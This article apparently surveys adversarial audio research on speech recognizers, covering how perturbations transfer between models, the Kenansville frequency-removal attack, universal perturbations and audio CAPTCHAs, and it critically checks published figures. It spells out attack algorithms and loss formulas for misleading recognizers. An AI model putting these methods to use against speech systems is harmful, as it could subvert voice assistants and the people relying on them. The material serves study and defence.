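# When Adversarial Audio Transfers Between Speech Models

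## What does it mean for adversarial audio to transfer?

A speech recognizer is a model that turns speech into text for uses such as phone assistants, dictation software and automatic captions. Adversarial audio is sound altered to make a recognizer transcribe it wrongly, ideally without a human listener noticing much. The alteration is called a perturbation.

An attacker who has a copy of a speech recognizer can compute a perturbation from its parameters. Companies usually keep the parameters of their commercial recognizers private, so the attacker instead computes the perturbation on a model they do have, the proxy model, and feeds the resulting recording to the model they want to mislead, the victim model. If the recording also misleads the victim model, the attack has transferred. Attacks transfer readily between image classifiers but much less often between speech recognizers, partly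 because of how speech recognizers work.

### From waveform to text

A digital recording is a list of numbers, often 16,000 for each second of sound. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on speech systems, describes how a traditional recognizer turns this list into a sentence. The recognizer finds the stretches that contain speech, filters out high-frequency noise and cuts the remaining audio into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds. At 16,000 numbers a second, each frame holds about 320 numbers.

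The recognizer then boils each frame down to a few features. For years the standard choice was mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which take four operations to compute:

1. A Fourier transform measures how much of each frequency the frame contains.
2. A set of filters groups the frequencies on the mel scale, which approximates human pitch perception. A frequency of f hertz sits at 2595 × log₁₀(1 + f/700) mels, so 1,000 Hz is about 1,000 mels but 8,000 Hz only about 2,840. High frequencies therefore get coarser treatment than low ones.
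3. A logarithm compresses differences in intensity, roughly as the ear does.
4. A cosine transform rewrites the result as a sum of smooth waves. The recognizer keeps the waves that hold most of the information and drops the others.

A neural network takes these features and gives, for every frame, a probability for each character. In older designs this is a recurrent network, which carries information from frame to frame so that earlier sounds affect how it interprets later ones. A decoder then searches for a likely sequence and merges the repeats, so that "hheellllo" becomes "hello".

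Many current recognizers differ from this in both their features and their networks. Neural networks handle overlapping features well, so they don't need the cosine transform. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) already described plain filter outputs as displacing MFCCs. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's Whisper, which takes these outputs as a log-mel spectrogram, with wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, which start from the raw waveform and learn their own filters. Transformers, which can relate any frame directly to any other, have largely replaced recurrent networks. The best-known negative results on transfer come from older models that use MFCCs and a recurrent network.

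### Targeted and untargeted attacks

In a targeted attack the attacker wants one particular sentence, the target text. In an untargeted attack any wrong transcript will do.

Write x for the recording, δ for the perturbation and f for the proxy model, and let L be the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from a given text. For a targeted attack with target text t, the attacker looks for the δ that minimises

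L(f(x + δ), t) + c‖δ‖²

where the second term penalises loud perturbations and c sets how heavily. For an untargeted attack they maximise L(f(x + δ), y) instead, where y is the correct transcript, and keep δ under a fixed size. The method is much the same in both cases. The attacker computes the gradient, meaning how a tiny change to each number in the recording would change the loss, takes a small step in the helpful direction and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.

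The attacker computes all the gradients on the proxy, so the perturbation can exploit quirks of the proxy that the victim does not share. This mismatch hurts targeted attacks more than untargeted ones, because a sentence has a vast number of wrong transcripts and only one is the target.

### Scoring the transcript

The usual measure is the word error rate (WER), which is the number of words inserted, deleted or substituted, divided by the number of words in a reference text. The character error rate (CER) is the same calculation on characters. Whether a high or low WER means a strong attack depends on the reference text. In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, Olivier and Raj (2022) measure untargeted attacks against what the speaker said, so a high WER means a strong attack. They measure targeted attacks against the target text, so a low WER means a strong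 attack.

Suppose the speaker says "play some music", the target text is "call my mother now", and the victim's output is "call my brother now". Against the speaker's real words, the output has three substitutions and one insertion. Four errors over three words give a WER of 133%, so this is a complete success as an untargeted attack. WER exceeds 100% whenever the errors outnumber the words in the reference.

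One word in four differs from the target text, a word error rate (WER) of 25%. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) scores targeted attacks as 1 minus WER, with a floor of zero, which gives 75% here. Scoring by character gives 89%, because two edits over 18 characters is a character error rate (CER) of 11%. Yet the phone calls the wrong person, and an exact-match metric would score the same output as zero. A "75% success rate" can therefore mean that three attacks in four produced the attacker's sentence, or that none did and each got three words in four right.

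The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), 10 × log₁₀(‖x‖²/‖δ‖²) decibels, measures how loud the speech is relative to the perturbation, so a higher SNR means a quieter perturbation. At 20 dB the speech has 100 times the power of the perturbation, and at 30 dB it has 1,000 times the power. As a rule of thumb, Olivier and Raj treat 20 dB as noise that does not disturb comprehension and 30 to 40 dB as imperceptible, but they warn that hearing does not follow such formulas closely.

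### Targeted transfer near zero

Abdullah and colleagues tested targeted transfer under conditions that should have favoured it. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source recurrent recognizer, on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which fixes a model's starting point. From LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, they picked 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly. They then ran a widely used gradient attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, with eleven target texts such as "open the door".

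This produced 17,243 recordings that worked on the proxy. None produced the target text on another copy, and the target text was not among the victim's ten most likely transcripts either. The team next trained copies that also shared the random seed, and still no recordings transferred. They attribute this to the graphics processors, which introduce small random differences during training that are enough to give two supposedly identical models different decision boundaries. A second attack method, projected gradient descent, produced another 239,968 recordings, and none of those transferred either.

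They got some transfer only by making the task almost trivial. Their target was the transcript the model already ranked second for the unaltered recording, something like "Mary belittled a lamb" for "Mary had a little lamb". Even then, 6.5% of the quieter perturbations and 40% of the louder ones transferred.

The result also holds beyond DeepSpeech. Olivier and Raj repeated the Carlini–Wagner attack between newer recognizers trained on transcribed speech, including Transformers, and the victims' WER against the target text stayed between 86% and 108%. In one pair, the models shared an encoder, the part that turns sound into internal representations. Untargeted perturbations transferred easily between those two models and raised the WER against the true text to 121%, but targeted perturbations still failed, with a WER of 86% against the target text. The main exception is recognizers with self-supervised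 pretraining, a first round of training on unlabelled audio, where Olivier and colleagues found substantial targeted transfer.

Chen and colleagues disputed the near-zero finding at the time. They ran the same kind of gradient attack on DeepSpeech but added a noise model during optimisation so that the perturbation had to survive small disturbances. Five of their ten target phrases transferred to Microsoft's speech service, and three of those five also transferred to later DeepSpeech versions. But their perturbations were loud, with an SNR of about 4 to 12 dB, so the carrier sound (a two-second clip of a song) had only about 2.5 to 16 times the power of the perturbation. They also counted a success if the phrase appeared anywhere in Microsoft's top five transcripts or DeepSpeech's top ten. This lenient count cannot explain the whole disagreement, because Abdullah's team also checked the top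 ten and found nothing. The loudness and the noise model are more likely reasons.

A stronger counterexample is *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), whose attack got four online speech services to recognize all ten of its commands. The recordings had an average SNR of 21.9 dB and were made without querying the services. The older Carlini–Wagner attack failed with all ten commands on every service. The new attack starts from a synthetic voice speaking the command, mixed into a song as quietly as possible, rather than from silence or random noise. It then refines that mixture on four proxy models at once. With a single proxy the average success rate was still 81%, so the synthetic voice probably accounts for much of the success. Listeners who wore headphones and could replay the clips made out 23% of the commands.

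The near-zero result applies only to perturbations that a standard gradient attack builds on one conventionally trained recognizer and that contain nothing resembling the spoken target. It doesn't show that targeted attacks never transfer.

### Which parts of a recognizer block transfer?

In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2022), Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues investigated why transfer differs so much between speech and images. They used an ablation study, changing one component at a time and measuring the effect. Transfer between full-size recognizers stayed at 0% whatever they changed, so they built a small one, with about 250,000 parameters, MFCC features and a simple recurrent network, that recognized the spoken digits one to nine. For each variant, they trained five copies in exactly the same way, made targeted perturbations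 on each and tested those perturbations on the other four.

| Version of the digit recognizer | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|
| Control | 42% |
| Trainable layers in place of MFCCs | 60% |
| Convolutional layer in place of the recurrent network | 88% |
| One label per recording in place of a character sequence | 99% |
| Vocabulary of 30 words in place of 9 | 19% |
| Four digits per recording in place of one | 4% |

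All the variants reached an accuracy between 92% and 95%, so the differences do not come from some of the models being broken.

The researchers think that MFCCs remove fine spectral detail and so give the network smoother, more robust decision boundaries. The effect of the output format is easier to see. When a recognizer assigns a character to every frame, the perturbation has to produce the intended character in each one on a model it was not made for, and errors in a few frames can turn "cat" into "hat". With a single label per recording, that difficulty disappears, and the transfer rate comes close to the 100% that the same team measured between small image classifiers.

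Longer sequences transfer less often for a related reason. If each digit transferred independently with a probability of 42%, all four would transfer about 3% of the time, close to the 4% in the table. On the same crude assumption, a fifteen-word sentence would transfer about twice in a million attempts. The vocabulary figure is harder to interpret because with 30 words the five copies also agreed with each other less often on ordinary speech (87% of the time, down from 92%), which may explain some of the drop.

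These results come from small-scale experiments on older designs, so applying them to real recognizers is an extrapolation. The team also trained full-size recognizers without a recurrent network, and no adversarial audio transferred between them, so removing one obstacle is not enough when the others remain. Many recognizers now in use have neither MFCCs nor a recurrent network, but they still produce long sequences from large vocabularies, which this evidence suggests are the hardest obstacles to overcome.

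### Three checks for any transfer claim

Papers on this subject count very different outcomes as successful transfer. Fang and colleagues required an exact match, but needed only one working recording per command, however many others failed. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, counted an untargeted attack as successful once the CER passed 50%. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, set no threshold and checked whether the WER was far higher on attacked audio than on clean audio. *Hearing the Unspoken* reports transfer where the victim's WER rose from 2% on clean speech to at most 19%, a large relative increase that still leaves roughly four words in five correct.

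Studies also differ in how they measure the loudness of the perturbation. Nafez and colleagues require an SNR of at least 27 dB, which means the speech has about 500 times more power than the perturbation. Neekhara and colleagues instead compare the loudest instant of the perturbation with the loudest instant of the speech. Speech has sharp peaks and many quiet moments, while a perturbation can stay near its maximum throughout. A peak difference of 32 dB therefore usually corresponds to an SNR well below 32 dB, so the two kinds of figure should not be compared directly.

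The noise baseline is the error that ordinary noise of the same strength as the perturbation causes on the same victim. Without it, a rise in WER may show only that the victim is sensitive to noise. Exact-match targeted attacks hardly need this baseline, since random noise won't make a recognizer output a chosen sentence like "call my mother now". Scores that give partial credit do need a reference point. Olivier and colleagues note that two random sentences have a CER of about 80 to 85%, so chance alone would give a character-level score of 15 to 20%. For untargeted attacks, the noise baseline is essential and must be measured on the victim. Neekhara and colleagues showed that their perturbation did far more damage to DeepSpeech, their proxy, than random noise with the same peak level, but they reported no such comparison for the WaveNet-based recognizer on which they tested transfer.

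## Why can removing faint parts of speech confuse many recognizers at once?

Speech recognizers process sound differently from people, and researchers have used this difference in attacks for more than a decade. In *Cocaine Noodles*, Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues (2015) asked whether attackers could exploit it. They worked with commands that a person hears as noise but a recognizer still transcribes, and described how criminals might use them to defraud people or install malware.

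These recordings became known as hidden voice commands. According to the survey by Abdullah and colleagues, one early method took 32 hours, while a 2019 method from the same research group took seconds and about ten queries to the recognizer. The size of the gap between human and machine perception is debatable. Lepori and Firestone (2020) point out that people often perceive more than they can report, so a listener who can't write down a hidden command may still have perceived some of it.

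In *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019) reversed the aim and tried to make recordings that people still understand but recognizers get wrong. The title comes from a recognizer that transcribed "no evil" as the name of a Florida town. They first presented the method as a way for dissidents to keep automated phone surveillance from flagging their calls. In the version published in 2021, they dropped the surveillance scenario and described a general untargeted attack.

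### How the edit works

The attack needs no gradients and no knowledge of the recognizer's network. It has four steps:

1. Split the recording into components, some strong and some faint.
2. Set every component below a threshold to zero.
3. Add up the remaining components, which gives an ordinary recording again.
4. Send this recording to the recognizer. If the transcript is still correct, raise the threshold and repeat. If it is wrong, lower the threshold to see whether a gentler edit also works.

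For the first step the researchers used two methods. The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) rewrites a recording of N numbers, x₀ to x_(N−1), as a sum of pure frequencies. For frequency number k it computes

f_k = Σ xₙ e^(−2πikn/N), summed over n from 0 to N − 1.

The result, f_k, is a complex number. Its size gives the strength of the frequency, and its angle gives where in its cycle the wave starts. Setting f_k to zero deletes that frequency from the recording.

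The other method, singular spectrum analysis (SSA), builds its components from the recording itself by finding recurring shapes in the waveform. It ranks these shapes by how much of the sound each accounts for. The attack drops the lowest-ranked shapes, as engineers often do to remove noise from a signal.

The researchers used binary search to find a threshold, halving the remaining range with each query. Trying thresholds one after another could take as many queries as there are components. One second of audio sampled 16,000 times a second has about 8,000 distinct frequencies, and 13 halvings are enough to narrow 8,192 possible thresholds to one. They used at most 15 queries.

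A small sum shows how little sound the edit can take away. Suppose a recording consists of three tones of different frequencies, with amplitudes 1, 0.3 and 0.05. Power goes with the square of the amplitude, so the tones have powers of 1, 0.09 and 0.0025 in relative units, or 1.0925 together. If the attacker drops the faintest tone, the perturbation is simply that missing tone, and the SNR is

10 × log₁₀(1.0925 / 0.0025) ≈ 26 dB.

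If the attacker also drops the middle tone, the missing power rises to 0.0925 and the SNR falls to about 11 dB. By the rule of thumb Olivier and Raj use, the first edit would not disturb comprehension, but the second might.

### Results on single words

The researchers edited recordings of the 1,000 most common English words and tested them on five recognizers: Google's standard service, Google's service for phone calls, Facebook's Wit, Mozilla's DeepSpeech 1 and CMU Sphinx, an older system that relies little on neural networks. They measured distortion as the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the original and edited waveforms. They set the limit for intelligible speech at the distortion caused by GSM, the compression used in second-generation mobile calls.

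Every recognizer got at least 85% of the words wrong before the edits reached that limit. DeepSpeech 1 was the least resistant and Google's phone service the most, which the researchers attribute to its training on noisy calls. With SSA, all five recognizers got at least half the words wrong at a distortion of 0.01, less than the 0.018 caused by sending speech over a modern mobile network.

The researchers also tested whether cruder methods would work as well. When they added white noise to 100 single-word recordings, Google's service misrecognized 35% of them. The noisy recordings scored 1.06 on a standard scale of phone-call quality, which runs from 1 (bad) to 5 (high). Deleting random slices of the audio caused more errors, up to 71%, but the quality score was only 1.7.

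This test is only part of the noise baseline needed to evaluate an untargeted attack. The noise was clearly loud, and the researchers did not match its strength to that of their edits. They also did not report the same quality score for the edited recordings or try the noise on the other four recognizers. The test does show that Google's service can recognize most words even when speech sounds terrible.

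### The transfer figures are estimates

In the word tests, the attacker could tune the edit on the target recognizer. The researchers give the following transfer rates for SSA recordings tuned on one recognizer and used on another.

| Recordings made for | Google (phone) | Google (standard) | Wit | Sphinx | DeepSpeech 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (phone) | – | 78% | 83% | 42% | 87% |
| Google (standard) | 13% | – | 65% | 22% | 70% |
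| Wit | 6% | 10% | – | 14% | 52% |
| Sphinx | 21% | 74% | 81% | – | 80% |
| DeepSpeech 1 | 3% | 7% | 31% | 12% | – |

Recordings made for Google's phone service transfer to the other four recognizers at rates of 42% to 87%, compared with 3% to 31% for those made for DeepSpeech 1. Transfer depends on the original target because some recognizers can lose more sound than others and still work. An edit that removes enough sound to defeat a robust recognizer will often defeat a fragile one too, but the smaller edit that barely defeats a fragile recognizer leaves enough sound for a robust one to work with.

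However, the researchers calculated these percentages from distortion measurements, without playing the recordings to a second recognizer. For each recognizer, they averaged the distortion of the successful recordings and treated that average as a hardness score. The transfer rate from recognizer f to recognizer g is the share of recordings made for f whose distortion is at least the average for g. If the average for g were 0.006, and 420 of the 1,000 recordings made for f had a distortion of 0.006 or more, the table would show 42%.

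This is a guess about transfer, and it could be too high or too low. A recording may have high distortion because its word is hard to spoil, in which case g may also transcribe it correctly. A recording with below-average distortion may still succeed because its word is easy to spoil. The formula also gives the wrong rate for a recognizer against itself. The researchers list this rate as 100%, which is true by construction because they kept only successful recordings. Their formula would give a lower number unless all the recordings had exactly the same distortion, because otherwise some would fall below the average.

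The published version has the same table and method as the preprint, but Abdullah and colleagues added a claim that the attack can succeed with zero queries to the victim. They argue that an attacker can tune recordings on a robust recognizer and then expect them to work on any other "with high confidence". Even taken at face value, the table shows a worst-case success rate of 42% for that approach. If the victim is Google's phone service, recordings tuned on any other recognizer in the table succeed at most 21% of the time.

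Some of the same researchers later tested such recordings on other recognizers. In *Attacks as Defenses*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022) wanted to build better audio CAPTCHAs, the spoken puzzles that websites use to tell people from software. They edited 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings to mislead DeepSpeech and sent them to the Google, IBM and Wit recognizers. They then counted how many speech sounds they would have to insert, delete or change to correct each transcript.

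| Attack made on DeepSpeech | Google | IBM | Wit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner (gradient) | 2.6 | 5.9 | 23.8 |
| Projected gradient descent | 13.6 | 24.5 | 19.8 |
| Kenansville | 49.3 | 49.8 | 48.4 |

This is much better evidence of transfer than the estimated table. The gradient attacks left Google's transcripts close to correct, while the Kenansville edits made all three services' transcripts badly wrong, even though they came from the proxy that the earlier estimate ranked weakest. But the researchers give no distortion figures for this comparison, so the Kenansville recordings may simply have lost much more of the sound. They also say they aimed all three attacks at random target texts, which is puzzling because the Kenansville attack can't be aimed at a chosen text.

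### Single sounds, speakers and phone calls

To find out which speech sounds are most sensitive, Abdullah and colleagues edited about 7,600 of them, one at a time, in 240 sentences from TIMIT, a standard collection of American English. The sounds averaged 31 milliseconds. With the Fourier transform, editing a vowel caused errors more often than editing a consonant, and did so at a lower threshold. With SSA, all sounds were about equally vulnerable.

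A vowel gets its character from formants, a few frequencies that resonate strongly in the mouth and throat. The researchers suspect that recognizers learn these patterns too exactly and fail when the details around them change. They say the two methods differ because each SSA component mixes several frequencies, so deleting a component doesn't reliably delete any particular frequency.

Editing one sound can change how a recognizer transcribes the words around it. Abdullah and colleagues posted a sample in which "the emperor had a mean temper" comes out as "syempre Hanuman Temple". The edited sound is the first one in "temper", yet the words before it were also transcribed wrongly. In another case, Wit transcribed an eleven-word sentence as "nope".

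To measure this spread, the researchers compared word counts in the transcripts before and after the edit, on a scale where 1 means the same words in the same proportions and 0 means no words in common. Wit averaged 0.36 and Google's standard service averaged 0.78. The researchers interpret these scores as seven and two wrong words, respectively, out of the next ten. That interpretation is loose because the measure ignores word order and doesn't count errors. DeepSpeech 1 scored 0.4 and its successor, DeepSpeech 2, scored 0.7. The researchers think the difference may come from the features, since DeepSpeech 1 uses MFCCs and DeepSpeech 2 learns its own filters from spectrograms.

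The same edits affect systems that identify who is speaking, which share their early processing steps with speech recognizers. The team trained Microsoft's speaker identification service on seven sentences from each of 20 people, then tested it on three more sentences per person, each with one edited sound. Vowels were again the most sensitive. The researchers estimate that an attacker would need to edit about one sound in 33, or one every eight words, to have a good chance of being misidentified. Here SSA succeeded more often than the Fourier transform but needed heavier edits.

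For the phone test, the team took recordings that had already misled a recognizer, sent them over AT&T's mobile network and the internet to an iPhone, and had the recognizers transcribe what arrived. Many were still transcribed wrongly, and edits made with the Fourier transform remained more effective overall than SSA edits. The researchers think phone compression blurs the finer changes that SSA makes. But a phone line also causes transcription errors, and they report no error rate for unedited words sent along the same route. The test therefore shows that sending the recordings over the phone often doesn't restore correct transcription, but not how much of the remaining error comes from the edit.

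### Why would a recognizer need sounds that people ignore?

Abdullah and colleagues argue that the attack works because recognizers learn to use faint components of speech that people ignore next to louder ones. A recognizer trained only to get the transcript right will use any pattern that helps, however faint. Olivier and Raj add that recognizers tend to use high frequencies more than people do.

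Many recognizers share this weakness because deleting a frequency changes the features that every network receives, whereas a gradient attack exploits the details of one network. According to the survey by Abdullah and colleagues, engineers write the feature extraction in older systems by hand instead of letting the model learn it. Two recognizers with quite different networks can therefore start from almost the same features.

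Removing faint parts of speech probably changes the network's input more than it changes the sound, because feature extraction takes the logarithm of the power in each frequency band. A band with a thousandth of the power of the loudest band contributes almost nothing to the total, so removing it would be barely audible. On a logarithmic scale, though, that band is only three powers of ten below the loudest. If the edit empties it, its value drops to the minimum the software allows, which may be many powers of ten lower.

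The 2019 preprint directly examines the inside of a recognizer in one experiment, which the researchers left out of the published version. They passed original and edited words through DeepSpeech 2 and measured how much the output of each of its 13 layers changed, relative to that output's normal size. The change was largest in the early convolutional layers, which learn features that people would otherwise design by hand. It was smaller in the recurrent layers but persisted to the output.

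Abdullah and colleagues conclude that the convolutional layers are the main source of the weakness. The measurement is consistent with this but can't prove it, because any change to the sound passes through the early layers first. Running ordinary noise of the same strength through the model would have shown whether the pattern is specific to this attack. The result suggests that learned features don't prevent the weakness, since DeepSpeech 2 does not use MFCCs.

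*Attacks as Defenses* instead attributes the confusion to the empty frequencies left behind when faint components are removed. Natural recordings always contain a little energy at every frequency, so a recording with completely empty frequencies is unlike anything in the training data. Adding random noise fills those frequencies without restoring the lost information, so it should help if the empty frequencies cause the confusion, but not if the recognizer needs the information that was removed.

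Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues tested this on 560 recordings of letters, digits and short words with four commercial services. Without added noise, the edits made Google's service fail on more than 90% of the recordings before the distortion passed the GSM limit. With added noise, it still got about half right at that limit. Microsoft and IBM showed the same pattern, but Wit did not.

So the empty frequencies seem to explain a good part of the effect. But the test favored the recognizers. The researchers made 230 noisy copies of each recording, at 46 noise levels, and counted the attack as successful only if every copy produced an empty transcript. With so many attempts, some correct transcripts may have occurred by chance. The recordings that still failed fit the original explanation, and both mechanisms may well contribute.

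Training a recognizer on edited speech is an obvious defence. Abdullah and the Kenansville team tested it in one small experiment, training models to recognize ten keywords from recordings without their faint frequencies. The models became less sensitive to the attack, but their accuracy on normal speech fell from 85% to 79% when the training data lacked frequencies weaker than 2% of the strongest one, and to 57% when the cut-off was 8%. The team warns against drawing conclusions from such a simple set-up.

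### Do listeners notice the edits?

The researchers call their changes imperceptible and support this with a listening study. They recruited 89 people online and kept 61 after removing incomplete and repeated entries. Each participant listened to a conversation of about a minute over an automated phone call and typed what they heard. The researchers had edited some parts of the conversation but did not tell the participants.

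The participants' mean accuracy was 0.98 on the normal parts and 0.90 on the edited parts. If the edits had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 2.4% of the time (p = 0.024). The researchers had set their significance threshold at 0.01 before the study, so they report no significant difference and conclude that the edits are no obstacle to comprehension.

That conclusion is too strong. At the more common threshold of 0.05, the same result would count as evidence that the edits make speech harder to understand. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss. The difference here was about 0.3 standard deviations, and a study with 61 people and a threshold of 0.01 would miss an effect of that size more than half the time. The planning figures don't show that the study was large enough. Abdullah and colleagues say they designed it to detect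 an effect size of 0.05, but the minimum of 51 participants they calculated fits an effect size of about 0.5.

The data are also inconsistent. For edited speech, the researchers list 56 correct answers out of 61 for a male voice and 61 out of 61 for a female voice, which average 0.96, not 0.90. If 0.96 is right, the edits did little harm, but if 0.90 is right, they caused errors for several people who had no trouble with the normal speech.

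In either case, most participants understood most of the edited speech. The study did not measure whether they noticed anything odd. People can write down a sentence correctly and still think it sounded strange.

### Tests on newer recognizers

The original tests used recognizers from 2019 or earlier. In 2022, Olivier and Raj repeated the Fourier version on seven newer ones, including Transformers and several versions of wav2vec 2.0, and found it much weaker. When the SNR was above 20 dB, the edit barely raised the WER of any of them. Below 20 dB it raised the WER more, but people could easily hear the edit. In the three-tone example, removing only the faintest tone would keep the SNR above 20 dB, where the edit has little effect.

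Olivier and Raj's test differs from the original in ways that could explain part of the gap. Abdullah and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for each recording until the recognizer failed, while Olivier and Raj applied the same SNR to all recordings. Olivier and Raj also used whole sentences from audiobooks, where a recognizer can use context to guess an unclear word, while the original word tests offered no context. They note that the two teams measured distortion differently and that the original sample recordings were of lower quality than LibriSpeech. They suggest that the attack may work best on speech that is already hard to recognize.

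An edit at a fixed SNR doesn't depend on the recognizer, so every recognizer can receive the same edited file. The 2022 experiment is therefore a fairly direct test of the zero-query claim, more direct than the estimated transfer table. On clean read speech, the claim failed when the edits were small enough for listeners to overlook.

*DistriBlock* (2023), a paper on detecting adversarial audio, has figures for two more wav2vec recognizers, one for Mandarin and one for German.

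| SNR of the edit (Mandarin / German) | Error rate, Mandarin | Error rate, German |
|---|---|---|
| 6 dB / 7 dB | 62% | 49% |
| 11 dB / 12 dB | 22% | 27% |
| 21 dB / 23 dB | 5% | 11% |

At the quietest setting the errors are few, and the recognizers would make some of them on unedited speech anyway. At the loudest setting the edit removes roughly a fifth to a quarter of the sound's power, which is too much to call faint. A gradient attack computed on the same two recognizers produced error rates of 90% and 102% at 24 and 27 dB. The comparison favours the gradient attack, which had full access to the recognizers, but it shows how much less effective the simple edit is.

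Results for this attack on Whisper, or on other recognizers released since 2023, are hard to find. Recognizers that cope well with background noise may not cope well with missing frequencies. *Speech Robust Bench* (2024) tested other kinds of adversarial attack and found that Whisper and two Nvidia recognizers, Canary and Parakeet, did best with ordinary noise and distortion, but wav2vec models held up better against perturbations made for a specific recording. The wav2vec results are also a poor guide to Whisper because an emptied band could matter more in Whisper's log-mel spectrogram than in a raw waveform.

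### Audio CAPTCHAs

Websites could use the same weakness in audio CAPTCHAs, which blind users depend on. Speech recognizers now solve many of these CAPTCHAs, and adding ordinary noise makes them harder for people too. The Kenansville attack is meant to produce speech that people understand but unknown recognizers get wrong, which is what a CAPTCHA needs.

Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues compared 20 published attacks for use in CAPTCHAs and found that Kenansville came closest to being suitable. However, anyone trying to break the CAPTCHA could counter the attack by adding noise before sending the audio to a recognizer. The researchers could remove enough of the speech for the attack to survive the added noise, but then people could no longer follow it. In a study with 201 listeners and phrases of three or four words, transcripts of the more heavily edited audio averaged 3.1 word errors,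 and more than 55% of participants left theirs blank.

They therefore designed a variant called Yeehaw Junction, which removes the faint frequencies as before, then cuts the strongest ones down to a fixed height. They tested the result with added noise. Cutting the peaks leaves each one at its original frequency, which people mostly rely on to tell vowels apart, but removes the shape that a recognizer expects, and noise can't restore it. Listeners made 1.2 word errors on average with this version, compared with 1.5 for Google's reCAPTCHA.

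The researchers measured transfer for this variant by sending the recordings to other services, and counted a success only if the service returned an empty transcript. Recordings made for Microsoft's service worked on Google's 93% of the time, on IBM's 97% and on Wit 81%. Recordings made for Google, IBM and Wit worked on Microsoft's service only 54%, 31% and 43% of the time, respectively. Microsoft's service also needed the heaviest flattening. These measurements show the same asymmetry as the estimates in the Kenansville table, although flattening the loudest frequencies is a different edit from removing the faintest.

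If a recognizer has a 19% chance of identifying each character despite the edit, and the characters are independent, it would solve a six-character CAPTCHA about 5 times in 100,000. That figure assumes the attacker uses an unmodified commercial service. The researchers also trained small recognizers specifically on Yeehaw Junction recordings, and the best one identified 51% of single characters and words. At that rate, it would get six in a row right about 1.8% of the time, which is above the 1% at which the researchers consider a CAPTCHA broken. A heavier edit reduced this to about 0.5%.

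## Does a sound that fools one recognizer on any speech also fool others?

The edits and gradient attacks described so far have to be worked out separately for each recording, which makes them hard to use on live speech. A universal perturbation is one fixed sound that the attacker computes in advance and adds to whatever anyone says. Nafez and colleagues point out that it has a weaker effect on each utterance than a perturbation made for that utterance alone.

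A "universal" noise works across utterances, but not necessarily across models. It can ruin the transcription of almost every sentence on the recognizer it was made for and still have little effect on another, because it may exploit a quirk of the first recognizer that affects every sentence. There is good evidence that one noise can work across utterances, but the evidence that it works across models is weaker, and most of it comes from loud perturbations.

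### How to build one noise for all speech

Neekhara and colleagues built the first universal perturbation for a speech recognizer by adapting a method that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had developed for images. They look for a perturbation δ that meets two conditions:

max |δᵢ| < ε

P[CER(f(x), f(x + δ)) > 0.5] ≥ p

The first condition limits loudness by keeping every number in the perturbation between −ε and ε. In the second, f(x) is the recognizer's transcript of the clean recording x, and p is the share of recordings on which the attacker wants to succeed. An attack on a recording succeeds if the perturbation changes the transcript by more than half its length in characters. The comparison is with the recognizer's own transcript of the clean recording, so mistakes it makes anyway don't count.

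The algorithm builds the perturbation up gradually:

1. Start with silence, so δ = 0.
2. Add δ to a training recording and transcribe the result. If the CER is already above 0.5, move on to the next recording.
3. Otherwise, look for the smallest extra change r that pushes the CER above 0.5.
4. Add r to δ, then clip the result, which means setting any number beyond ±ε back to ±ε.
5. After going through all the recordings, measure the success rate on a separate set. If it is below p, go through the training recordings again.

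Step 3 is the difficult one. An image classifier gives one label, so the original method only has to push an image across the nearest boundary between labels. A recognizer has such boundaries for every frame of the audio, and a CER above 0.5 means crossing many of them. Neekhara and colleagues therefore approximate the smallest change by minimising

c‖r‖² − L(f(x + δ + r), f(x))

where L is the loss measured against the recognizer's clean transcript. The minus sign rewards a wrong output. At each step the attacker moves every number in r by a fixed amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, and stops once the CER passes 0.5.

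The perturbation was trained on 5,000 clips from Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteer recordings, with DeepSpeech as the recognizer. It lasts about nine seconds, so the attacker trims it to fit shorter utterances and pads it with silence at the end for longer ones.

The perturbation worked about as well on new speech as on the training clips. At ε = 300, where its peak was about 32 dB below the speech's peak, it succeeded on 89.5% of the training clips and 89.1% of unseen ones. The gap stayed below three percentage points at every loudness tested, so the perturbation was not just overfitted to the training clips.

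It also did much better on DeepSpeech than random noise with the same peak, but that comparison slightly favours the attack. Uniform random noise between −ε and ε has an average power of ε²/3, while a perturbation that stays at its limits has a power of ε², which is 4.8 dB more. An optimised perturbation repeatedly clipped to those limits may come close to this maximum. Noise of equal power would have been a fairer baseline, although a difference of under 5 dB is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

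### From DeepSpeech to WaveNet

Neekhara and colleagues then added the same perturbations to speech and tested it on a recognizer based on WaveNet, a convolutional network they had not used to make the perturbations.

| Peak relative to speech | Success on DeepSpeech | Success on WaveNet | Mean CER on WaveNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| −38 dB | 72.5% | 27.0% | 37% |
| −36 dB | 80.5% | 31.2% | 40% |
| −32 dB | 89.1% | 42.1% | 47% |
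| −30 dB | 88.2% | 63.3% | 60% |

The perturbation clearly affects WaveNet, but much less than DeepSpeech at the quieter settings. Between the last two rows, raising the peak by 2.5 dB adds 21 percentage points on WaveNet and nothing on DeepSpeech, where the attack had already levelled off. Ordinary noise could produce a similar rise as it gets louder. The random-noise test covered only DeepSpeech, so there is no way to tell how much of the 63.3% comes from the perturbation's design and how much from its volume.

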